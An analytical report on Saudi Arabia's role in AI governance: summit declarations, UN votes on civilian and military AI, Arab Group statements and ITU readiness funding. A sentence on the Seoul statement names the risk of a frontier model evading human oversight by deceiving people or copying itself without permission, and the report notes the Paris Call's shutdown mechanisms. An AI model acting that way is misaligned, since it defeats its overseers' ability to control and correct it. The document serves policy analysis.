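# Saudi Arabia's role in international AI governance: Bletchley, the UN and the ITU

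## Who acts for Saudi Arabia on AI, and what it signed at Bletchley and after

International AI governance is the loose collection of summit declarations, UN resolutions, technical standards and expert bodies through which governments try to agree on how to develop and use artificial intelligence. Saudi Arabia takes part in much of it. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the non-binding statement on AI risks that 28 countries and the European Union agreed at a UK summit in November 2023. It speaks for the Arab states on AI at the United Nations and has AI agreements with many governments. It also pays for AI work at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications and digital technology standards.

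The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), founded by royal order in August 2019, usually represents the country at AI summits. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs its board, and its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, leads the summit delegations. SDAIA writes national AI policy and manages government data. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology oversees the digital economy and the technology industry. The telecoms regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, licenses operators, manages radio spectrum and handles much of the country's business with the ITU. The foreign ministry's missions in New York and Geneva handle votes and negotiations at the UN. In practice these roles overlap. Alghamdi was in Geneva in July 2026 during the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all member states. Arab News' *Saudi, UNESCO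 officials discuss AI cooperation* (2026) reports that he met the head of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

These forums differ in what they can require of a state. The AI summits have no founding treaty, and their declarations record intentions without creating legal duties. UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's own affairs, such as its budget. The ITU's treaties bind its members, for example on the use of radio frequencies, but its technical standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. UNESCO's conventions bind the states that ratify them, but its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI obliges members only to report on what they have done.

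Much of the English-language coverage of Saudi officials at these meetings comes from the state-run Saudi Press Agency, either directly or through newspapers that reprint it. This coverage is a good guide to what the Saudi government wants people to know, but the official texts and lists of signatories are a better guide to what Saudi Arabia agreed to.

### What the Bletchley Declaration asks

The Bletchley summit mainly concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledges that such models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or a failure of control, and identifies cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The list at the end includes Saudi Arabia among the countries "represented", a weaker term than "signed",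 which most press reports use.

The governments then set an agenda with two parts and add a promise about research.

The first item is to identify risks of shared concern, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and keep that understanding current as capabilities grow. A government can do much of this by sending competent people to meetings and reading what they bring back.

The item on national policy is more demanding, at least on paper. Signatories are to build "respective risk-based policies" for safety, which include more transparency from private developers, suitable evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and the public-sector expertise to use them. A government that took the list literally would need staff able to examine a frontier model. But the same sentence allows approaches to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and it sets no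 date, budget or minimum, so a country could publish a set of ethical guidelines and truthfully say it had done its part.

The signatories resolve to support an "internationally inclusive" network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, through existing and new forums. Saudi Arabia has followed up most clearly on this promise, through the International AI Safety Report, discussed below.

The Bletchley Declaration uses its strongest language for companies developing frontier AI systems, assigning them a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. No Saudi developer was at the frontier in 2023, so Riyadh could endorse that passage without giving any Saudi firm new responsibilities. The declaration also welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity, which is closer to the work Saudi Arabia has since funded at the ITU and hosted with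 UNESCO.

Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023) reports that Alghamdi called for collaboration and a shared understanding of frontier risks, but spoke at greater length about adapting to AI and about its benefits. The examples were AI for detecting breast cancer, a screening tool for the eye disease diabetic retinopathy with accuracy of up to 92 per cent, and a programme with Google Cloud to train 25,000 women worldwide in AI skills. The account does not mention testing models or regulating their developers.

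Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023), drawing on the Saudi Press Agency, also lists meetings during the visit with the British AI minister, Viscount Camrose, with ministers from the Netherlands and Singapore, and with a senior UNESCO official. The talks covered cooperation in general terms, and the article mentions no resulting agreement.

### From Seoul to the Paris Call

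Four more texts followed over the next three years. Saudi Arabia is on the official lists for two of them.

| Text | Official list | Saudi Arabia | What it asks on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes | Shared understanding of risks, national risk-based policies, support for research |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | National risk frameworks, thresholds for severe risk, shared testing guidelines |
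| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Little new; it commends Bletchley and Seoul |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Nothing specific to them |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments by 10 November | No | Common evaluations, published findings, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting |

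The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is the most demanding text that Saudi Arabia has joined. In it, ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and in promoting credible outside evaluation of models developed there that could pose severe risks. They also planned to help identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Such a model might, for example, meaningfully help non-state actors build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the next summit. They also planned to share testing methods and data through AI safety institutes, the public bodies that some governments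 had begun to set up to evaluate advanced models, "or other relevant institutions".

Little of this detail reached Saudi readers in English. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit* (2024) mentions cooperation on safety tests and a commitment to assess risks, but it omits the thresholds and gives as much space to public services, small businesses, climate and food security.

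Saudi Arabia is not among the 60 signatories to the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), held in Paris in February 2025, though the United Arab Emirates and Morocco are. The United States and the United Kingdom are also missing. Saudi Arabia had accepted language on human rights at Bletchley and again at Seoul, so it is only a guess that it objected to the Paris statement's call for AI that is "human rights based" or its reference to gender equality. Nor did staying off the list allow it to avoid safety duties, because the statement contains hardly any. On safety, the statement praises the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, then turns to access, jobs and energy.

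A year later Saudi Arabia returned as an endorser, listed 70th of 92 on the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. This declaration has the widest support of the five texts and requires the least of its endorsers. They "take note of" a series of charters, platforms and playbooks, nearly all of which the text describes as voluntary. Its passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". It does not use the word "frontier" or mention catastrophic harm. The endorsers include China, Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States, so endorsement reveals almost nothing about a government's position.

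Saudi officials nonetheless welcomed the New Delhi declaration. GCC Business News' *Saudi Arabia supports New Delhi AI Declaration; Drives Vision 2030* quotes a statement in which Alghamdi linked it to the kingdom's own plans for skills, digital infrastructure and secure systems. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia highlights responsible leadership at AI Impact Summit in India* (2026), SDAIA's deputy chief strategy officer, Abdulrahman Habib, told a summit session that countries should unify their efforts on responsible and ethical use. This emphasis fits the declaration's focus on spreading AI, which Saudi Arabia presents itself as doing in an orderly way.

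The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 returned to frontier models in much more detail. Its signatories, companies as well as governments, commit to a common framework for evaluating the models and to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories promise to share information about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Saudi Arabia is on neither list, but the text remained open to new endorsements.

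Only nine governments signed the Call, so Saudi Arabia's absence is not unusual and should not be given much weight. The United States, China, Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates did not sign either. The Call is also not especially strict. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that it lacks teeth, and the text contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk. However, Bahrain's signature weakens any explanation based on the Gulf states' general caution about such commitments.

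Saudi Arabia signed a specific text in Seoul but did not sign in Paris in 2025. Its record is therefore not consistent with signing whatever its hosts propose or with avoiding anything specific.

### The safety report and the Global Partnership

Saudi Arabia has also joined two efforts that continue between summits. One is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI that grew out of Bletchley and is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing the Saudi Press Agency, says SDAIA took part in the 2026 edition, for the second year running.

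Saudi Arabia's role in the International AI Safety Report has been closer to reviewing than drafting. Independent researchers write the report and have the final say over its content. Governments that back it each nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and also has members from the UN, the EU and the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries. The Saudi nominee for the interim edition of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025 was Fahad Albalawi of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA). The Saudi account of the 2026 edition does not name anyone. A seat on the panel lets a government see the evidence early and dispute it, but more than 30 countries had the same chance, and the published report does not show whose comments led to which changes.

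Even so, SDAIA's involvement follows through on Bletchley, which asked its signatories to build a shared understanding of frontier risks and to support research on them. SDAIA contributed its name and someone's time to the main report that resulted. The report covers subjects that Saudi speeches at the summits mostly passed over, including loss of human control.

The other body is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which began as a G7 initiative and now sits at the OECD. Its over 40 members work together on AI policy and applied research. Alghamdi announced Saudi Arabia's entry at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and Saudi Gazette (2026) reported that it was the first Arab country to join. One stated aim was to extend AI risk monitoring to the Middle East. Membership is useful because it brings a place in discussions among countries that had been coordinating their AI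 policies for years, but it creates no duty to regulate.

The same article ranks Saudi Arabia third in the world for contributions to the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a public database of national policies, with more than 60 submissions. This figure counts the documents a government has sent in, but does not measure how good they are, whether anyone enforces them at home, or whether another country has borrowed from them.

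### Signatures against conduct

None of these texts is enforceable, so Saudi Arabia is best judged by what it has done at home to act on what it endorsed. The steps that would count most are setting up a public body that tests frontier models, joining the international network of such bodies, and publishing risk rules that apply to the models themselves.

No Saudi body is publicly known to test frontier models. SDAIA's announcements concern principles, guides and frameworks for organisations that use AI. SDAIA may evaluate models internally before government agencies adopt them, which would be sensible for a body that runs so many state data systems. But evaluations that nobody outside SDAIA can see would contribute little to the shared testing that the ministers described in Seoul.

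The network began without Saudi Arabia. The day before the ministers met in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which laid the groundwork for the network. The guest list may explain why Saudi Arabia did not sign, since all the signatories were large or technically advanced economies. It is a weaker explanation for Saudi Arabia's absence from the launch in November 2024, because the ten founding members included Kenya. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Saudi Arabia may have joined or applied since, but the Saudi Gazette article on the Global Partnership, which lists the kingdom's credentials in AI governance, mentions neither.

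The record on risk rules is better. SDAIA launched a National AI Risk Management Framework on 14 July 2026, which Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) describes as a national reference for government and private organisations adopting AI. It covers identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks. Akhbaar24's Arabic report, *"سدايا" تطلق الإطار الوطني لإدارة مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*, adds that the framework rests on seven principles, covers the full risk management life cycle and includes a worked scenario. It also calls the document a guidance reference, and guidance of this sort carries no penalties. Elshaeri (2026), in *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, places the framework in the context of faster AI adoption by Saudi companies and agencies.

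The risk framework is one of a series of Saudi AI governance tools. SDAIA's spokesman said in Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026) that the kingdom began work on AI ethics principles in 2021 and published them in 2022, before the first AI safety summit. Habib, by then SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, said in Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that Saudi Arabia had more than twelve governance tools. He described the risk framework as a way to judge the type, severity and likelihood of a system's risks.

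The Saudi framework for organisations that adopt AI partly meets what Saudi Arabia agreed to in Seoul. The ministers spoke of managing risks from the "design, development, deployment and use" of frontier models, and the framework deals with deployment and use. A hospital or ministry that follows it should be less likely to hand a serious decision to an unreliable system. Deciding whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a different task, which requires testing the model and comparing the results with a threshold. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the Saudi framework sets such thresholds.

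Saudi Arabia could reasonably argue that, read strictly, the Seoul passage on outside evaluation has not yet applied to it. The passage covers models that a country's own developers produce and that could pose severe risks. Saudi Arabia has built Arabic language models, including SDAIA's ALLaM, but these have not been at the frontier. Most of the other countries on the Seoul list could argue the same. This argument is weaker for thresholds, which the ministers planned to identify together, regardless of where the models came from.

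Alghamdi has described the problem somewhat more sharply since 2023. At a press briefing in Riyadh in September 2026, covered in Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تحذر من مخاطر تسارع الذكاء الاصطناعي دون حوكمة* (2026), he warned against giving consequential decisions to AI systems without enough oversight. He said the aim was for governance to keep pace with innovation and preserve the human role, not to slow innovation down. The July framework is a fitting response to this concern, which is about how institutions use AI and is quite different from the loss of control feared at Bletchley.

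### Whether signing shows influence

Arab News published favourable views of the Gulf states' involvement within days of the Bletchley summit. In its article *Experts hail Gulf involvement in groundbreaking AI agreement* (2023), Eric Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, said the Gulf states' invitation recognised that the region "isn't just a consumer but a contributor to this technology". Brijesh Singh, a consultant at the Indian technology company Wipro, answered doubts about the declaration's practical value by saying that intent is crucial. He also thought the Gulf countries, as neutral parties between the United States and China, could help turn discussion into workable methods.

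Xing has a point about the invitation. The British government asked fewer than 30 countries to sign the declaration, including two from the Gulf, and a host would want a country with money, energy and ambitions in AI to take part. But the invitation shows that others think Saudi Arabia matters, not that it influenced the text. Neither expert names a clause that it proposed, softened or blocked. Xing's evidence about research also comes mostly from the Emirates. And both men thought that people were exaggerating the threat from AI, so they are slightly unusual experts to cite on the importance of a declaration about catastrophic harm.

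Bletchley's signatories "resolve", "encourage" and act "as appropriate", and 28 governments with very different politics could agree because none of them had to change a law. To a sceptic, Saudi Arabia's signature therefore shows about as much as Rwanda's or Chile's: the government was present and found nothing in the text it could not accept. That seems right about the declaration's legal content, but it slightly understates the declaration's effect, which included a yearly scientific report with a Saudi nominee among its advisers.

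Singh's prediction is the easiest of these claims to check. Three years later, the Paris Call, with its common evaluations and incident reports, is the closest any summit text comes to a set of working methods. Bahrain, not Saudi Arabia, was the Gulf state on its opening list.

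## How Saudi Arabia votes and speaks on AI at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopts separate resolutions on civilian and military AI. The civilian resolutions deal with development, access and governance, and the Assembly has usually adopted them without a vote. The military resolutions go to a recorded vote, which shows where each government stands. Saudi Arabia went along with the main civilian resolutions and has abstained on most of the military ones.

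### The civilian resolutions and the Scientific Panel

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a US-drafted text on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, in March 2024. A Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity followed in July. Both passed without a vote because no member objected strongly enough to ask for one. Saudi Arabia therefore did not ask for a vote on the American text, which urges states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the first resolution and more than 140 the second, so even co-sponsoring them would reveal little about a government's priorities.

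Resolution 79/325, again adopted without a vote, in August 2025, created a standing Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence on the technology. It also created a standing Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where a Saudi minister spoke in July 2026.

The consensus broke in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on who should sit on the panel. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports overwhelming approval, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Saudi Arabia most likely voted in favour, since it welcomed the panel on behalf of the Arab states four months later, but it may have abstained or been absent.

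The panel's members come from 33 countries and serve in a personal capacity, so a Saudi expert among them would not represent the Saudi government. Governments deal with the panel mainly through the General Assembly, where the panel's co-chairs give briefings up to twice a year.

UN members were much more divided over a more recent draft on governing civilian AI. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved it on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would have the Assembly endorse the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian uses of AI. The United States and the European Union objected.

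The draft's purpose is close to what Saudi Arabia has called for at the UN, but this is not enough to infer how it voted. Saudi Arabia belongs to the Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries, with 134 members. The draft received only 79 votes in favour, so at least 55 G77 members did not vote for it.

### What Saudi Arabia said for the Arab Group

The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, gave the Assembly their first briefing on 19 June 2026. The Saudi ambassador, Abdulaziz Alwasil, replied on behalf of the Arab Group, the Arab states that make joint statements at the UN. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an unofficial, automatically generated record, contains his whole statement in English.

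Alwasil began with how governments should make decisions about AI. Global governance should be comprehensive, participatory and "based on consensus among member states", and it should take account of different levels of development. The group then made four demands:

- Each state should have the sovereign right to set its own AI policy according to its priorities and conditions.
- Developing countries should have fair access to technology, infrastructure, data and compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models.
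- Richer countries should share knowledge and technology and support research, in ways that narrow the digital gap.
- Ethical frameworks should promote transparency and accountability and respect privacy and human rights, "while taking into consideration cultural specificities" and each state's values.

The demand for consensus would affect future UN rules the most, because any member could block a rule it disliked and the rules that passed would tend to be general. Together with the claim to sovereign control of national policy, it would give the Arab states a say in global rules and considerable protection from them. The statement also welcomed contributions from companies, universities and civil society, but reserved a "crucial role" for member states in any new arrangement.

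The clause on human rights can be read in two ways. It might only mean that a country should be able to apply shared principles in its own language and institutions, which few governments would dispute. It might also let a government treat a right as optional where it conflicts with official values. The statement mentions no specific right or cultural practice, so it is unclear which reading the group intended.

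Uruguay, speaking for the G77 at the same meeting, made many of the same points about access, training and technology transfer. It went further by asking the panel how countries could pay for AI infrastructure and deal with intellectual property barriers. It did not raise cultural values or a sovereign right to set policy, although it did mention "technological autonomy". Most Arab states also belong to the G77, so the Arab Group's points on culture and sovereignty are a fair guide to what it wanted to say separately.

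In its statement, the European Union tied AI to human rights and democratic principles without the Arab Group's qualification. It also asked how the panel would handle conflicts of interest among members with links to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, while the Arab Group put no questions to the co-chairs. The EU proposed subjects for short reports between the annual ones, including cybersecurity, children and malicious use by non-state actors. It was mostly concerned with protecting the panel from outside pressure, whereas the Arab Group mostly wanted decisions to stay with governments.

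Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, on Behalf of the Arab Group, Stresses Shared International Responsibility* carries the Saudi Press Agency's account of the speech. Much of the account matches the transcript, including the passages on sovereignty, human rights and the role of member states. According to the account, the kingdom also emphasised the need to address misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, but the transcribed Arab Group statement contains nothing about these or any other misuse of AI.

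The transcription software may have missed the deepfakes passage, since it garbled names and inserted stray phrases elsewhere in the meeting. Alwasil may also have skipped that part of the prepared text, because the Assembly's president had set a five-minute limit for groups and warned that the microphones would cut off. Still, the transcribed statement has no obvious break, and the missing passage is the one that best supports the agency's headline about AI risks. Until an official text settles whether Alwasil delivered the passage, it shows only what Riyadh wanted to tell readers. The agency's summary also omits the calls for consensus and for access to compute and data.

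The statement is weaker evidence of Saudi leadership than it may appear. The chair of the Arab Group in New York rotates every month, so Saudi Arabia may have spoken only because it was its turn. A group text also reflects what all the members can accept, so it is hard to tell which parts any one government wanted. Recorded votes show each government's own position, and on military AI Saudi Arabia has voted differently from most of the Arab Group.

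### The military votes

Draft resolutions on military AI go first to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, which includes every member state. The Assembly then votes on them again in plenary. The results below give votes in favour, against and abstentions.

| Subject | Where and when | Result | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 2023 | 164–5–8 | Abstained |
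| AI in the military domain | First Committee, November 2024 | 165–2–6 | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain | Assembly, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command | First Committee, October 2025 | 115–8–44 | In favour |
| AI in the military domain | First Committee, November 2025 | 163–5–5 | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain | Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Abstained |
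| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command | Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Did not vote against |

The resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea introduced in 2024, makes few demands. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the first version encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks and to share knowledge voluntarily with developing countries. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. The second version added a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026. The UN secretariat estimated the extra cost at about $78,000.

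Very few states joined Saudi Arabia in abstaining on these texts. In the roll call on the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), it abstained with Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran and Nicaragua. Seventeen other Arab states voted in favour, and Somalia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates did not vote. In December 2025 Saudi Arabia was again the only Arab state to abstain. By then Morocco was among the sponsors, and Tunisia and Djibouti had added their names.

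The First Committee also voted separately on 14 paragraphs of the 2025 text. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that Saudi Arabia abstained on all of them. Only Belarus and Nicaragua did the same. Most other states with reservations withheld support from only some paragraphs. India, for example, abstained on two that concerned human rights law and voted for the resolution as a whole.

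Austria and a group of co-sponsors put forward the resolutions on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on such weapons, highlights the 2025 text's warnings about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the Assembly also used the text to ask the parties to an existing convention on conventional weapons to finish the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to later negotiations. This is closer to making law than anything in the military AI resolution, but it is not a ban.

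The United Arab Emirates, a Gulf state with similar ambitions in AI, abstained with Saudi Arabia in 2023 but voted in favour in 2025, so it evidently found the text acceptable. It did not take part in the Assembly's 2024 vote on the wider question of military AI, or in the committee's 2025 vote.

Saudi Arabia supported the strictest of the three texts, Mexico's resolution on nuclear command. The resolution, as printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The UN's voting list shows that in committee Saudi Arabia voted for the whole text and for the two paragraphs that members voted on separately. It was not among the nine states that opposed the resolution in the Assembly five weeks later, and nothing suggests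 that its position had changed.

### Possible reasons for the abstentions

Saudi Arabia gave no explanation of vote when the First Committee dealt with military AI on 6 November 2025. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) records explanations from seven other governments, including two that abstained, Belarus and Iran. The UN's account of the December plenary gives no Saudi reason either. The reasons suggested below are therefore inferences, though the other governments' explanations help narrow the possibilities.

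Saudi Arabia may have objected to the two of the 14 paragraphs that apply human rights law to military AI, as India, Russia and the United States did. India said that humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs such situations and that human rights law is outside the committee's remit. A Saudi objection would fit the Arab Group's caution about human rights, but it cannot explain an abstention on the whole text, because Saudi Arabia could have done as India did. It also abstained on paragraphs that had nothing to do with human rights, including the one that set up the Geneva meeting.

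Several governments disliked the phrase "responsible" use of AI. Iran called it ambiguous and selective. Mexico supported the resolution but complained that the sponsors had decided what responsible use meant before the members could agree on it. It also worried about giving weight to talks among small groups of like-minded countries. The Arab Group said in June 2026 that it wanted consensus among all states, and a government with that aim might well share these concerns.

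But Saudi Arabia's vote for the nuclear resolution is hard to reconcile with a principled preference for consensus. In committee, fifty-two states opposed that resolution or abstained, compared with ten on military AI.

Belarus gave the explanation that best matches the Saudi voting pattern. It abstained on the whole text and on all 14 paragraphs, saying that the resolution lacked clear definitions and that existing bodies could already handle the subject, namely the UN Disarmament Commission and the expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But Saudi Arabia also abstained on the autonomous weapons text, which supports that same expert group. This suggests that a preference for existing bodies explains at most part of its voting.

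Deference to a larger power does not explain Saudi Arabia's votes well. Saudi Arabia abstained on the military AI resolution in both 2024 and 2025. The United States voted for it in 2024 and against it in 2025, after the Trump administration decided to reject UN efforts to control AI. China voted in favour both times, although it abstained with Saudi Arabia on autonomous weapons in 2025.

The explanation that best fits all the votes is that Saudi Arabia wants to keep its armed forces' options open. It has no nuclear weapons, so a demand for human control over nuclear command restrains only other countries. Rules on autonomous weapons or on military AI in general could one day apply to equipment that Saudi forces buy or develop. Abstaining avoids both endorsing early language that others might later cite as an agreed norm and openly opposing a text with more than 160 supporters. One objection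 to this explanation is that both texts are so mild that they would barely limit anyone, and states with far larger military AI programmes, including China, supported one of them. Habit may also play a part, since Saudi Arabia abstains on other arms control texts, such as the 2025 resolution on transparency in armaments, though most Arab states also abstained on that one.

### Human oversight in speeches and votes

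In a speech to the Security Council in November 2026, Saudi Arabia, which has no seat there, called for human oversight of AI. This echoed Alghamdi's warning in Riyadh two months earlier. Yet Saudi Arabia keeps abstaining in votes on military AI.

The speech does not strictly contradict the votes, because a government could want firm human control over weapons and still find the military AI resolution inadequate. Two of the resolution's supporters thought it too weak on this point. Mexico regretted the resistance to clear language on significant human control, and Egypt said that the text should not mention human control "in a thinned out manner". Saudi Arabia voted for the text on nuclear command, which included a plain demand for human control.

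Saudi Arabia abstained without making the argument that Egypt and Mexico made. Both of them voted for the resolution and then put their criticism on the record, where the sponsors could respond to it in the next draft. Egypt also belongs to the core group that works on the text and offered to help update it. Because Saudi Arabia did not explain its abstention, the sponsors have no stated objection to address, and the abstention groups it with Iran and Belarus, which have quite different complaints.

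The gap is wider on autonomous weapons, where human oversight is the central issue. Governments that want binding rules on human oversight need the negotiations that the 2025 resolution encouraged, but Saudi Arabia withheld its support. In the votes above, Saudi Arabia has backed human control only for weapons it does not possess, though that does not make the Security Council speech insincere.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons are moving slowly. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), another Associated Press story, reports that talks in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. Russian opposition weakened the outcome, which fell short of what rights groups wanted. Saudi Arabia therefore has about two years to say what kind of human control it would accept over its own weapons.

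## What Saudi Arabia funds and hosts at the ITU, UNESCO and other bodies

Speaking for the Arab Group, Saudi Arabia asked richer countries to help others gain access to AI. It also funds some of this work itself. The best-known example is the ITU's framework for measuring AI readiness, or how well a country is equipped to adopt AI. Riyadh has a UNESCO-affiliated research centre and has hosted UN meetings on AI ethics and internet policy. Funding and hosting give a government access to officials and some say in what an organisation works on, but only evidence from other governments could show that their policies changed as a result.

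### How SDAIA came to fund the readiness framework

SDAIA and the ITU announced a memorandum of understanding, a usually non-binding agreement to cooperate, around the time of Saudi Arabia's first Global AI Summit in October 2020. According to the press release *Saudi Arabia and International Telecommunication Union Announce MOU to Support AI* (AIwire, 2020), the projects "could potentially include" a framework for tracking how countries were responding to AI and which policies worked best.

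The idea became a funded project at the second summit, in September 2022. According to the announcement carried by Zawya, the ITU agreed to develop readiness frameworks for areas such as health and transport "with funding support from SDAIA". On paper, SDAIA did not control the research it was paying for, because the ITU would define the method and its network of experts would help carry out the study and check the results.

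The announcement gives no sum. The ITU's *Report on Voluntary Contributions and Sponsorships Received in 2025* (2026) lists no cash payments from SDAIA or for AI readiness that year. SDAIA may have paid earlier, since the ITU published the first version of the framework in 2024.

The seven Saudi entries in the 2025 list come to about 596,000 Swiss francs, or 2.4 per cent of the total. The largest, 166,500 francs from the Saudi telecoms regulator, was for work on electronic waste. Only three of the seven mention AI, and they total 85,000 francs in sponsorship for the ITU's AI for Good summits, from a consultancy and the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh. South Korea's science ministry gave about 375,000 francs for AI projects and events in the same year.

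Saudi Arabia also pays regular membership contributions, and the ITU counts it among the largest contributors to its budget. The ITU says this in *Partnering for an inclusive, intelligent, and sustainable digital future*, a page that ends with thanks to the kingdom for sponsoring a 2026 forum, so the description is more a courtesy to a donor than an assessment.

### How the framework works

The ITU presented a preliminary study in May 2024 and the first full version at the third Global AI Summit in Riyadh that September. The researchers looked at 30 uses of AI, in fields such as road safety, farming and health, and asked what each needed to work. The ITU's *AI Ready* (2024) groups these needs into six factors.

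| Factor | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open data | Whether developers can get usable data | Saudi Arabia's public data platform, which includes health and transport data |
| Access to research | Whether AI researchers work with specialists in the field | Estimating a driver's intoxication from breath and chest movement |
| Deployment and infrastructure | Sensors, networks and computing power | Cameras placed 30 to 50 centimetres from wheat to detect disease |
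| Standards | Trust, security and products that work together | Farmers able to choose between suppliers of sensors |
| Open-source developer community | Shared code that others can build on | Public software tools for connected sensors |
| Sandbox pilots | Places to test a system before real use | Simulated disasters, for which real data are scarce |

These factors measure the capacity to adopt AI, not the ability to test whether a frontier model is dangerous.

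The second version, ITU's *AI Ready* (2026), adds 13 more detailed dimensions, each with its own metrics. Countries, companies and other organisations use them to assess themselves. For instance, a forestry agency planning to use AI against wildfires could measure the delay between detecting a fire and responding to it, and then any reduction in the area burnt.

Users can leave out a metric or give it a weight between 0 and 1, according to their priorities. This makes the framework flexible but hard to use for comparisons. Suppose a country scores 90 out of 100 for connectivity and 30 for data quality. These invented scores average 60 if they count equally, but 80 if connectivity has a weight of 1 and data a weight of 0.2. A government might have good reasons for choosing those weights, but nobody could fairly compare its 80 with a neighbour's 60. CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI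 readiness assessment framework*, a summary from a civil society project, notes that the ITU does not present the framework as a way of ranking countries.

The ITU is also building a toolkit that takes in a user's reports and data and returns an evaluation, a list of gaps and recommendations. It was still a pilot in January 2026, with a launch planned for 2026 or 2027.

The framework is easily confused with an ITU ranking that put Saudi Arabia first in the world in 2025. According to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Ranks First Globally in ITU Digital Readiness Framework 2025* (2026), a notice from the Saudi communications ministry, the country scored 94 out of 100, one point ahead of Finland and Germany. That ranking uses 117 indicators of digital policy, regulation and governance. It does not measure AI readiness and did not come from SDAIA's agreement with the ITU.

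### Who has used it

No government is publicly known to have completed an assessment with the AI readiness framework. The closest activity is the Plugfest, which the ITU and Saudi Arabia launched at the 2024 summit. Its participants work on AI projects using local data, models or training programmes, and the ITU gives some of them cloud computing credits. The ITU drew the framework's 13 dimensions from these projects, and 88 experts from 38 countries advised on the work. These contributions helped shape the framework but were not government self-assessments.

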